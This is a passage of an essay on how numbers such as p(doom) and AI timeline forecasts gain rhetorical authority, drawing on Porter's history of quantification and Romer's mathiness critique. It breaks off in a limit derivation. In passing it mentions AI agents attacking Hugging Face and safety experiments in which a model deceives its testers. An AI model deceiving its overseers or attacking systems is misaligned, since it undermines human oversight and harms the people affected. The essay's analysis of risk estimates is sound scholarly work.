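# Quantification as rhetoric: the authority of numbers in debates about AI risk

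## The numbers in dispute and what it means to call them rhetoric

People who argue about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often express their views as numbers. Some publish a p(doom), their probability that AI will kill everyone or cause a comparable disaster. Others publish a date by which they expect AI to reach some level of ability, usually based on a timeline model, an explicit calculation that turns assumptions about AI progress into a date or range of dates. Newspapers repeat both kinds of figure, and campaigners cite them as reasons to slow AI development. Critics answer that many of these numbers are guesses that readers mistake for findings.

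In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Readers can tell from this that someone inside a leading company takes extinction seriously and considers it much more than a remote possibility, but not how he arrived at the figure, and "above 10%" could mean anything from 11% to near certainty. The newspaper's summary also shortened "within the next decade" to "this decade", and The Irish Times used the earlier date too in *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). Moving the deadline from 2036 to about 2030 makes the claim much more alarming, because the same probability then applies to about four years instead of ten.

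The date comes from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026) gave February 2027 as their model's median date for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human team working without AI. The update shows some of the steps behind the date. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised METR) and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone and entered that into their model to get the date.

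So if METR's estimate is about right and the model captures how automation feeds back into research, the milestone will probably arrive very soon. Outsiders can hardly check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). But they can see how much the choice of model matters, because simpler extrapolations in the same post by Lifland and colleagues give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

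### Frequencies, credences and distributions

A frequency is the share of observed cases in which something happened. If 300 of 10,000 drivers had an accident last year, the frequency was 3%. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, such as Hubinger's 10%.

Credences need not be arbitrary. An insurer who expects next year's drivers to crash at about the same rate also holds a credence, and it is a good one because it rests on a long record of similar drivers. Nobody has a record of civilisations that built advanced AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw this contrast in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. Hegemon's *We’re all going to die?*, by a political scientist, is more accepting of percentages for unprecedented events, as long as everyone understands that they express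 subjective confidence. It argues that treating them like lottery odds creates an illusion of precision.

Surveys make frequencies and credences easy to confuse, because they report how many people hold a given credence. In the latest survey of AI researchers, which the Hungarian outlet Portfolio described in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of the worst outcomes. The 51% is a frequency, the share of respondents whose credence was 10% or higher. Surveying ten times as many people would estimate that share more precisely, but would do little by itself to show that 10% is the right credence to hold.

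A distribution spreads probability over all the possible answers, and its median is the point with half the probability on either side. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. Quoting only his median, 2034, leaves out the 25% chance he gives to dates up to 2027 and the 25% he gives to dates after 2045.

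A distribution can describe disagreement among many people as well as one person's uncertainty, and then the choice of summary matters a good deal. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalysed the answers of 1,321 AI researchers to a 2023 survey question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median was 5%, but a minority of very high answers pulled the mean up to 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. A journalist could accurately report either "5%" or "16%", but either figure alone would hide how widely the researchers disagree, which is the most informative fact in the data.

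A Monte Carlo simulation estimates the distribution of a model's results when its inputs are uncertain. Suppose a milestone requires five doublings of some measure of AI ability, and each doubling takes between three and six months. A computer picks a length at random from that range, multiplies it by five, records the result, and repeats this ten thousand times. If every length in the range is equally likely, the median is 22.5 months. The ten thousand results are consequences of the modeller's assumptions, not observations. If the modeller changes the range to four to eight months, the median rises to 30 months, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

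The February 2027 date comes from a further step, in which Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures where AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive distribution had assigned under 4% to a speed-up that large. The new median therefore depends on simulated futures that they themselves had thought improbable. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the date moved later. Discarding runs that contradict new evidence is standard and sensible, but it can't repair a model whose structure is wrong, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they have no firm explanation yet for why theirs missed. "Sometime in 2027 or 2028, if METR is right" seems to me to avoid the false precision of "February".

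### Where the numbers come from

Surveys of researchers supply the most quoted probabilities. The research group AI Impacts ran the one above in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It invited authors from six leading AI venues at 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 responses (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 of them. According to Portfolio, the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. A quarter of respondents answered 1% or less, as Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

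Wording has a large effect on dates in these surveys. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but for the automation of every occupation the 50% date was 2098. There is decent evidence that the medians for the risk question depend less on wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that respondents received variants of the question at random, and that in 2023 all three variants had medians of 5% or 10%. These results don't show whether the people who declined to answer think differently.

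Other expert surveys cover much milder events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round study of 272 experts, in which "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

Forecasting tournaments put precisely worded questions to people, often including superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts), and reward or grade the answers. The best current example uses a standing panel instead of a tournament. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert's probability of this by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock is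 now involved in a project that uses AI systems to make such forecasts. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that the systems' forecasts put the chance of AI killing around a billion people by 2050 below 5%.

Hubinger's figure is relatively low among those given by named individuals. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects others, including about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and reportedly 70% from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies current AI, told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

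Explicit models produce most of the dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" (an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers) from late 2029 to mid-2028. The change came partly from new measurements of the length of task that AI systems can complete, and partly from Kokotajlo cutting the task length he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this way of setting the threshold had "huge weaknesses", since it is unclear whether any finite task length corresponds to the milestone. An explicit model therefore still depends on personal judgments, but readers can see where they enter, which they can't with a bare opinion.

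The probabilities are hard to compare, because the events and conditions behind them differ so much.

| Who | Stated probability | Event | Deadline and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, in Portfolio | 10% (median) | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No deadline |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | 2% or 10% (medians) | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100; slow or rapid progress to 2030 |
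| Experts, in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Over 10%, for each of 18 risks out of 24 | For example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion lost | 2025–2030; business as usual |
| Hubinger, in the Los Angeles Times | Over 10% | Human extinction | Within a decade |
| Irving, in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* | About 50% | Human extinction | No deadline stated |
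| Williams, in the same work | Reportedly 70% | Human extinction | Within three years; no regulation or coordinated slowdown |

"Ten percent" appears in four of the six rows but refers to a different claim each time, so its repetition does not show a growing consensus.

### Rhetoric, and three separate questions

When Narayanan and Kapoor write about p(doom), they use "rhetoric" as a complaint, as most people do in everyday speech. In an older, neutral sense, rhetoric is whatever makes an audience accept a claim, which can be evidence, a speaker's job title, a vivid story or a decimal point. Calling a number rhetorical in this sense describes its effect on an audience, and the number may or may not be accurate. For example, the FBI counted nearly 21 billion dollars in reported losses from cybercrime in 2025, about double the 2022 figure. That statistic will persuade a legislator more than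 the phrase "cybercrime is growing fast", and it is also based on actual reports.

People tend to conflate three questions about these numbers: whether the evidence justifies them, why people believe them, and whether publishing them improves criticism.

Hinton's remark about sensible estimates concerns whether the numbers are warranted. So does an argument by the philosopher Carissa Véliz, whom The Irish Times interviewed. She argues that predictions are all over the place because forecasters are clueless, so the predictions reveal little about the world. The wide spread does suggest that the answers don't rest on a strong body of shared evidence, but forecasters' ignorance is no reason to prefer a low number to a high one. Véliz thinks the superforecasters' low figures are probably closer to the truth, but that is also a claim about the size of the risk, and it needs evidence as much as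 Hubinger's does.

People may believe a number, even a correct one, for reasons that have little to do with whether it is justified. Harford wonders whether Hubinger's post got such a strong reaction because it followed an attack by AI agents on the company Hugging Face, or because of its "maniacally cheery exclamation mark". Repetition also makes a number more believable. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models and got a median of 10.0%, with far less spread than among human researchers. Of the models' explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like, and Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. A reader who sees 10% in a newspaper and then gets the same figure from a chatbot may well feel that it has been confirmed, although the chatbot is probably repeating published polls.

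Whether publication improves criticism is a separate question from whether the published number is accurate. Because Lifland and colleagues had put their August forecast on record, anyone could see in November how far it was from METR's estimate and start asking which assumption had failed. Hubinger's post contains no assumption to dispute. A badly wrong model can still improve criticism if it is published openly, because its errors are easier to find. Even if METR measured Anthropic's acceleration quite accurately, the redactions would keep outsiders from testing the result.

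The critics Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology that nobody has a validated method for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe on this scale, so published figures make vague intuitions look like measurements. They conclude that such figures are too unreliable to guide public policy, but they don't accuse forecasters of intending to mislead.

The defenders argue that concrete numbers, unlike vague warnings, allow other people to find mistakes. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) offer their own scenario as an example. They checked its quantitative predictions for 2025 and found that progress had been roughly 65% as fast as they had forecast.

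The two sides disagree less than the tone of the debate suggests. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel and considers it extremely valuable, so he does not object to numerical forecasting as such. The defenders' best example concerns the pace of AI progress, which people can check within a year, while the critics mainly object to estimates of the probability of extinction. Tetlock usually deals with vague expert predictions by defining the event, setting a deadline and waiting to see whether it happens. Harford calls this "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is human extinction.

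## Why numbers gain authority where experts are not trusted

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that experts in public life often adopted strict numerical methods because powerful outsiders did not trust their judgment. On his account, a profession's heavy use of numbers can be a sign of political weakness. The usual explanation for the prestige of numbers is instead that they succeeded in physics and astronomy and other fields copied them. Porter's theory seems well suited to AI safety, a young field whose members are trying to convince governments of something that nobody can demonstrate directly. Parts of the theory do fit, but the field's best-known number, p(doom), lacks the feature that gave the numbers Porter studied their authority.

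### How distrust produces rules

Members of a small group of specialists know whose measurements are careful and which results to doubt, and they settle many disagreements without written rules. Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, argues that this kind of skill, judgment and trust matters in every science, including the most prestigious. Jerome Ravetz, reviewing the book in *In Numbers We Trust* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997), singles out high-energy physicists, who rely heavily on what they know of one another when deciding which results to believe.

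This stops working when someone powerful outside the group, such as a legislature or a rival agency, suspects that "judgment" is a cover for favouritism or incompetence. Experts with enough standing can decline to explain themselves, but the rest need a defence that doesn't depend on the outsider trusting their character, and they usually turn to a numerical rule. The expert collects specified data, performs a specified calculation and accepts the result. Anyone else who followed the rule should get the same result, so it no longer seems to matter who did the work. Porter calls this mechanical objectivity. His faculty page at the University of California, Los Angeles, *Theodore Porter*, describes it as using rules "to confine and tame the personal and subjective".

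"Objective" here means impersonal, the opposite of "subjective", rather than true. An impersonal rule can still give the wrong answer every time. Porter's example is income tax. Nobody thinks the tax code sets each citizen's contribution at exactly the fair amount. People put up with fixed rules because the alternatives are worse. Citizens who decided for themselves what was fair would find excuses, and they would soon suspect officials with discretion of abusing it. Porter thinks such officials might even do a better job than the rules, but distrust would make the system unworkable.

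Experts who accept a rule give up discretion and get influence in return. Porter writes that economists who carry out cost-benefit analysis have "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence". Politicians let them take part in important decisions on the assumption that they add nothing of their own, and anyone who shows that they have been creative damages them badly.

The order in which disciplines adopted statistical tests gives this theory some support. Porter finds that social and biological scientists adopted them before physicists, who should have gone first if rigour had spread outwards from the strongest sciences. Within psychology, two of the earliest areas were educational testing and parapsychology, whose claims were so suspect that its researchers needed any evidence of objectivity they could find. In medicine, statistical methods accompanied drug regulation, because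 officials had trouble telling a doctor's judgment from arbitrariness. Porter grants that psychologists and sociologists also had ordinary scientific reasons to use statistics, since they study populations. So distrust is at most part of the explanation, and it explains the insistence on uniform rules better than it explains the use of numbers in general.

### Actuaries, French engineers and the Army Corps

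Experts in numbers can be hostile to numerical rules, as some British actuaries were in the Victorian era. Some insurance companies of the time collected premiums for years and then collapsed, leaving nothing for policyholders. A parliamentary committee asked actuaries how the government could tell a sound company from an unsound one. *Book review trust in numbers* (2024) recounts from Porter's book that the experienced actuaries of reputable firms replied that no formula could tell them apart. They said soundness depended on "judgment and discretion", and uniform rules might produce "uniform errors". One of them, Charles Ansell, had told an earlier committee that he feared the post of government actuary would go to a brilliant young mathematician fresh from university with no experience of the business.

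These men calculated for a living, and they objected to a procedure that would let an outsider check or replace their reading of the figures, not to arithmetic itself. The objection served their own interests. Ravetz adds that they wanted regulation to proceed through private understandings because, they argued, too much openness would alarm the public. They largely got their way because Parliament was willing to trust gentlemen of good reputation.

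American accountants made much the same argument in the 1920s and 1930s and lost. Their leaders said that accounts were often misleading without expert interpretation, and Porter agrees that even legal accounts can be. But regulators feared that investors would lose confidence without standard categories, and the profession set up its own standards board to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission from dictating everything. The accountants lost where the actuaries had won because they had less standing with the people they had to convince, not because their argument was worse.

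French state engineers had more standing than either. The Corps des Ponts et Chaussées, which planned the country's roads, bridges and canals, recruited from the most selective technical schools and had a secure place in the state. Its members did many economic calculations. In 1844 one of them, Jules Dupuit, worked out how to measure the benefit of a bridge by what its users would have been willing to pay, an idea that economists still use. Yet in Porter's account the engineers used calculations to inform their judgment, not as rules they had to follow. When critics pressed them to justify their choices, they could answer as an elite, which Porter defines as people entitled to exercise discretion over matters of public interest. France therefore had less binding rules than the United States, even though its economics was more sophisticated than American economics would be for decades. This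 is the best evidence in the three cases that mathematical skill does not by itself produce mechanical objectivity.

The US Army Corps of Engineers, which built harbours, canals and flood defences, ended up with rules for calculating costs and benefits. For a long time it had worked within a comfortable patronage system. The congressmen who oversaw it wanted projects for their own districts, so they didn't check its calculations closely. A flood control act of 1936 required each project's benefits to exceed its costs, and Congress soon passed similar requirements for navigation and irrigation. Porter says the law changed little at first. The Corps's much larger budgets mattered at least as much as the law, because they attracted opponents.

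Electricity companies regarded public dams as creeping socialism. They argued that the engineers had exaggerated the value of hydroelectric power by ignoring how demand varies over the day. Railway companies, which stood to lose freight to the waterways, sent representatives to congressional hearings and made the Corps explain how it had sampled shippers, how it forecast traffic and what interest rate it assumed.

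That last question could decide whether a dam was built. Suppose a dam costs $10 million up front and yields benefits of $600,000 a year for fifty years. Engineers who followed the rule correctly could approve or reject it, depending on the interest rate they used. At 3%, the future benefits are worth about $15.4 million today, a ratio of 1.54, so the dam passes. At 6%, they are worth about $9.5 million, a ratio of 0.95, so it fails.

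The opponents won few of these fights, but they made it very hard for the Corps to rely on its own discretion. Other government agencies made it harder still. The Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams in the dry western states, and the Corps both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive said the project should go to one or the other depending on the balance between irrigation and flood-control benefits. But each agency measured benefits its own way, and the two methods gave contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the public fight lasted more than a decade. To prevent another one, officials under the Bureau of the Budget pushed for uniform methods and brought in academic economists to apply them.

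In *Trust in numbers*, an essay for the reissue of the book, Porter stresses that the engineers adopted formal calculation reluctantly. They had told critics that planning was a matter of calculation, which was partly a pose, and opponents then held them to that claim in hearings and in court. Makeshift sums turned into formal procedures, which later generations admired as models of rational planning. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has since examined what experts lose when they have to reason in ways that outsiders can follow.

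### One scale for unlike things, and a grade for the number

A cost-benefit ratio also requires someone to measure flooded farmland, cheaper freight and electricity in the same unit. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens called this commensuration in their 1998 article *Commensuration as a Social Process*. It simplifies a decision by turning differences of kind into differences of amount, and whatever can't be expressed in the common unit tends to drop out of the discussion. Some people refuse to use a common unit at all. Espeland studied one such case, the Orme Dam in Arizona, a Bureau of Reclamation plan that would have flooded much of the Fort McDowell reservation. The Yavapai people who lived there objected to putting any price on their land, so a higher estimate of the costs could not have met their objection.

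A p(doom) also commensurates different outcomes. Suppose one researcher gives 4% to machines seizing control, 3% to an engineered plague and 3% to a permanent dictatorship run with AI, counting these as separate outcomes. A second researcher gives 10% to machines seizing control and 0% to the other two. Both report a p(doom) of 10%, but they should want different policies, since controls on DNA synthesis would address much of what worries the first researcher and nothing that worries the second. The expert study in the previous section has a similar problem, because it counts either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. Taken literally as an exchange rate, that threshold implies that a life is worth $100,000, a tiny fraction of the value US regulators use. The study's designers presumably didn't intend this, but they needed one category for many kinds of harm.

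There is still a good case for putting different risks on a common scale. A foundation that divides its money between malaria and AI is comparing them, even if it never writes the comparison down. People can also compare AI with other dangers more easily using a probability than a description of how frightening it is.

In their 1990 book *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy*, the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Ravetz proposed that a number in a policy document should carry its unit, its spread, an assessment of its reliability and a "pedigree", a grade for how it was produced. Part of the grade depends on the type of data. Experimental data score highest, followed by historical and field data, with educated guesses near the bottom and uneducated guesses at zero. A number can have a narrow spread and a low pedigree, as when ten people with the same training give guesses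 within two percentage points of each other.

For AI risk, a number's grade depends on which claim it supports. The survey median of 10% in the previous section gets a fairly good grade as a report of what the responding researchers wrote, but it rests on educated guesses at best when used as an estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity.

Ravetz warned in his review that when analysts hide the uncertainty in their inputs, their outputs become meaningless and people "put faith in numbers just because they are numbers". He cited as an example the calculations behind the US Strategic Defense Initiative, the 1980s missile-defence programme. But he noted that environmental risk assessment, where everyone knew that values and assumptions influenced the results, was stronger for admitting this openly.

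### How well AI risk fits the theory

The AI safety field has several features of Porter's exposed professions. Its members did much of their early work outside universities, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that they may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher who has studied the field since 2022, said in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that people post research on web forums without peer review and build on each other's work very quickly. She said many other researchers regard the work as pseudo-scientific. Researchers in that position have good reason to want evidence that doesn't depend on their field's reputation.

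Ahmed and her colleagues examined the field more systematically in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They describe overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk as one "epistemic community", which shares values and methods of producing knowledge. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism is the view that the far future matters a great deal morally. They analyse four sites where the community makes and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In their account, building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other, and members take the ideas with them into companies, universities and policy organisations.

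Ahmed's remarks on the podcast suggest that statistics serve a field that has to persuade outsiders. She said that the community has its own think tanks and polling organisations, which produce figures on how many people believe AI will kill everyone and pass them to the media and policymakers. She declined to call this a distortion, saying that established institutions have always worked that way. Her example concerns opinion polls, though, which follow a procedure that an outsider can repeat, so it is better evidence about how the field uses frequencies than about how it uses the credences in forecasts.

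Porter's theory has more trouble explaining how the community uses forecasts internally. He expects a close-knit group to rely on tacit understanding and save explicit numbers for strangers. Yet many people in effective altruism use explicit probabilities with each other to decide where to give money or what career to follow. *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* follows the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky in treating this habit as "an interesting experiment in gaining certain benefits" and not as the correct way to decide. The essay also sees a possible downside in a community culture that relies on such probabilities. Unlike the Corps, people who adopted numbers to make their own decisions were not forced to by a hostile committee, though the numbers may later have proved useful in public.

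The field also has some strengths. Ahmed points out that it had rich donors when it was still small. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which summarises her study, mentions a relatively small group's outsized influence on policy and its heavy reliance on trust and reputation. Money and access are not the same as public credibility, so people in the field could still feel exposed. But a theory that explains the use of numbers by a field's weakness becomes less convincing if any mixture of weakness and strength counts as evidence for it.

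The field also persuades with experiments. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* (2026), a conference paper by sociologists, looks at safety experiments that make speculative risks tangible, for instance by showing that a worrying behaviour can occur at all. An official may well find an experiment in which a model deceives its testers more persuasive than any percentage.

### An authority that p(doom) has not earned

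The comparison between cost-benefit analysis and p(doom) is weakest when it comes to rules for reaching a figure. According to Porter and Florin's *The Greatest Number*, people expected any two experts to arrive at the same cost-benefit figure. The Corps often fell short of this, as in the Kings River case, but critics could hold it to that expectation. Researchers have no set procedure for getting from the available evidence to a p(doom). Those who read the same papers give figures from below 1% to 70% and higher without breaking any rule.

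Nothing forces researchers to agree on their estimates of AI risk. An accountant who departs from the standards can end up in court, but a researcher who moves from 10% to 30% within a week faces no comparable penalty. This is also why newspapers give the person's name and employer along with the figure. When Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction above 10%, the number got attention because he works at Anthropic. In Porter's terms, he was in the position of the Victorian actuaries, asking outsiders to respect the judgment of an experienced insider, but he expressed that judgment as the kind of number that people usually get from a procedure.

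Most percentages in the news come from counts, trials or official statistics, and readers who have learned to respect those may extend that respect to a p(doom) because it takes the same form, even though someone arrived at it by reflection. How often readers do this is a question for psychologists, but Porter's history does show that the authority of numbers originally rested on people sacrificing their own discretion, which someone who states a p(doom) has not done.

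Other AI numbers deserve more credit. A timeline model resembles the Corps's calculations before uniform methods were introduced, because each group writes its own rules and chooses many of its own inputs. Forecasting tournaments also have real rules, but these apply to the organiser and the grading, and forecasters can reach their answers however they like. Porter's question about discretion is separate from the charge of mathiness, which concerns how loosely the mathematics connects to the evidence.

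The proposal in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* is closer to what Porter would predict. It is a code of conduct that would replace informal habits of sharing with a requirement to document and publish research materials, so that outsiders could challenge the community's claims. Its stated purpose is to let the field earn its influence and to give others a way to check it. If researchers adopted such a code under pressure from regulators, AI safety would have gone through much of what American accountants did.

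Bayesians have a good reply to the complaint about missing rules. They follow Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who worked out the theory of credences in the 1920s and 1930s, in treating a credence as one person's degree of belief, so it makes no sense to fault it for failing as an impersonal measurement. The rules that do exist govern how a person's beliefs fit together and how they change. Someone who gives 10% to extinction within ten years must give at least 10% to extinction within twenty, and everyone must revise their beliefs by the same formula when evidence arrives.

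Suppose an experiment gives a result that is twice as likely if AI will end in catastrophe as it is otherwise. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of catastrophe double. A person who started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, moves to 2 to 9, or about 18%. A person who started at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, moves to 2 to 99, or about 2%. Both have followed the rule, and they still disagree by a factor of about nine. The formula constrains them far less than the Corps's manual constrained an engineer, because it doesn't set the starting probability. With enough shared evidence the starting points would matter less, but people also disagree about how strongly each piece of evidence bears on AI catastrophe.

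The Bayesian reply works for the person who states the credence. "I believe this at about 10%" is honest, and it is more informative than "I am quite worried". The reply works less well when others repeat the number without saying whose credence it is, as in the two headlines quoted in the previous section about a "10% chance" of AI killing us all. The figure then reads like a property of the world, as a 10% chance of rain does. Forecasters can't control headline writers, but those who rely on this reply have some duty to keep saying that the number is their own credence.

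### Why a number's origin does not make it false

A field may need numbers in order to be believed, but that doesn't make the numbers wrong, and Porter doesn't claim it does. In his essay for the reissue, he says that he wants neither to condemn calculation nor to deny its plausibility. His own cases support this position. Regulators demanded statistical drug trials partly because they distrusted doctors and drug companies, and a randomised trial is still a much better test of a drug than a doctor's impression. The Corps needed a ratio above one to get a dam approved, but some of its dams were surely worth building.

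A number's origin can change how much it should move us. A figure is informative if it would have come out differently had the facts been different. If an agency finds a benefit-cost ratio above one for every project that a powerful congressman wants, that result is about equally likely for good dams and bad ones, so it gives almost no reason to think better or worse of a particular dam. Similarly, a reader who decides that a forecaster would have said 10% whatever the evidence should ignore the 10% and go back to the other evidence. It would be a mistake to conclude that the risk is near zero, because an uninformative forecast is not evidence that the danger is small.

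AI forecasts do somewhat better than a cynical reading of Porter would suggest, because evidence can overrule what would be convenient, at least for dates. *AI 2027*'s own follow-up found that progress in 2025 had been slower than forecast, which was unhelpful to anyone trying to create alarm. A personal p(doom) is much harder to check against evidence, since few people say in advance what would make them raise or lower it.

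The sociological argument also applies to everyone in the debate. A low estimate suits a company that wants to avoid regulation. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the *First Monday* special issue on AI and power that included Ahmed's study, argue that shaping discourse about the industry is "itself a form of power" (quoted in Hendrix, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, 2024). Critics shape that discourse too, and their careers and reputations depend on it. If a motive were enough to refute a claim about AI risk, it would refute high estimates, low estimates and the refusal to give any.

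## What the charge of mathiness says and how to test it

In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015), the economist Paul Romer accused eminent economists, including Robert Lucas, a Nobel laureate and his own former thesis adviser, of misusing mathematics. Romer, who shared the Nobel prize in economics three years later, coined the word "mathiness" for a style that looks like mathematical theory but "lets academic politics masquerade as science". He asked whether a paper's sentences follow from its equations, which is a different test from Porter's question of whether experts had given up their discretion by following a rule. A paper can fail Romer's test even if every equation in it is correct.

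### Two kinds of slippage

Romer describes good mathematical theory as linking words tightly to symbols and linking both to things people can observe. Mathiness leaves room for slippage between words and symbols, as when an author proves something about a variable and then describes the result in words that mean something else. It also leaves room for slippage between theory and evidence, as when an author presents a statement about a model as a statement about the world, although nobody has measured anything that connects the two.

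Romer's example of good practice is Robert Solow's 1956 theory of growth. "Capital" in Solow's equations was a variable that corresponded to figures in the national accounts, which in turn corresponded to machines and buildings that anyone could look at. Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott's 2010 paper, by contrast, added an input to production called "location", which has no unit of measurement and refers to nothing observable. McGrattan and Prescott nevertheless asserted that a country's supply of location is proportional to its population. Romer asks whether an extra 70-year-old retiree adds as much location as an extra five-year-old, which cannot be determined from the equations.

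The contrast is less clear than Romer makes it. He had praised Gary Becker for making the term "human capital" precise, but the economics blogger Noah Smith, whose Noahpinion (2015) listed the accusations paper by paper, doubted that anyone can really measure that either. The economist Brad DeLong quotes and answers Smith's objection in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Noah Smith, Paul Romer, “Mathiness”, and Baking the Politics into the Microfoundations*. He argues that Solow's model was useful mainly because it ruled things out, showing that higher saving and more machines could not explain most of modern growth. This seems a better defence than Romer's own, because few economic variables can be measured perfectly, but a useful theory should at least be falsifiable.

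Romer objected only when an author drew conclusions that the model didn't support. Many readers thought he was attacking unrealistic assumptions or too much mathematics, but in *Mathiness and Academic Identity* he denied both and said he wanted economists to use more mathematics. He also defended Lucas's right to explore a model in which somebody alive today already knows everything that anyone will ever learn.

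Romer based his prediction that mathiness could drive out careful theory on the "market for lemons", George Akerlof's 1970 model of trade in used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer a price based on average quality. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, so the average quality falls and buyers offer even less. Romer thinks readers who have wasted enough time on bad mathematical papers will likewise stop taking any mathematical paper seriously. Authors will then have no reason to do the hard work of linking their words to their symbols, and only mathiness will remain.

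Romer had little evidence that mathiness was spreading. A proof in a 2009 paper by Lucas required a fraction to be less than 1, but another formula on the same page made it greater than 1. Colleagues, reviewers and editors all missed the mistake. Romer did not call the mistake mathiness, but he took the failure to notice it as a sign that nobody was reading the mathematics. Joshua Gans, in *Mathiness* on Digitopoly, thought the claim that the problem was spreading was plausible but still needed testing. The analogy with used cars is also weak because each buyer has to inspect a car separately, whereas one person who checks a published proof can warn every other reader, as Romer did.

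### The order of limits in Lucas and Moll

Romer's most detailed accusation concerns the model of economic growth through learning in Lucas and Moll's *Knowledge Growth and the Allocation of Time* (2014). Each person in the model has a productivity level and divides their time between producing goods and looking for others to learn from. Anyone who meets a more productive person copies them. Copying would stop raising productivity once everyone had caught up with the most productive person, so Lucas and Moll assume there is no such person. The share of people whose productivity exceeds a high level $z$ is roughly $kz^{-1/\theta}$, where $k$ and $\theta$ are constants. With their main value of $\theta = 0.5$, doubling the level cuts the share above it to a quarter, but the share never reaches zero.

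Lucas and Moll say openly that this assumption, read literally, means that all knowledge exists at the start. For readers who "struggle with this literal interpretation", they offer an alternative in which knowledge starts limited and new knowledge arrives "at arbitrarily low frequency". They argue that the two versions are "observationally equivalent", which normally means that no data could distinguish them. If they were right, a reader who found the original assumption absurd could still accept the model.

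Romer's *Appendix* shows why the claim fails. Let $\beta$ be the frequency at which new knowledge arrives. In the original version of the model, growth settles at about 2% a year. In the alternative version, growth also eventually reaches 2% for any value of $\beta$, but it takes longer when $\beta$ is smaller. At any fixed date, growth can therefore be made arbitrarily close to zero by choosing a small enough $\beta$. In Romer's plots of several such economies, growth in year 300 falls from nearly 2% to nearly zero as $\beta$ falls.

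A simpler formula, which is not the one in the model, behaves in the same way:

$$g = 2\% \times (1 - e^{-\beta T})$$

Here $g$ is the growth rate in year $T$. If new knowledge arrives about once a century ($\beta = 0.01$), growth in year 300 is 1.9%. If it arrives about once in 10,000 years ($\beta = 0.0001$), growth in year 300 is only 0.06%, although by year 100,000 it is practically 2%. So the answer depends on which quantity goes to its limit first:

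$$\lim_{\beta \to 0}\,\lim_{T \to \infty} g = 2\% \qquad \text{but} \qquad \lim_{T \to \infty}\,\lim_{\beta \to 0} g = 0$$

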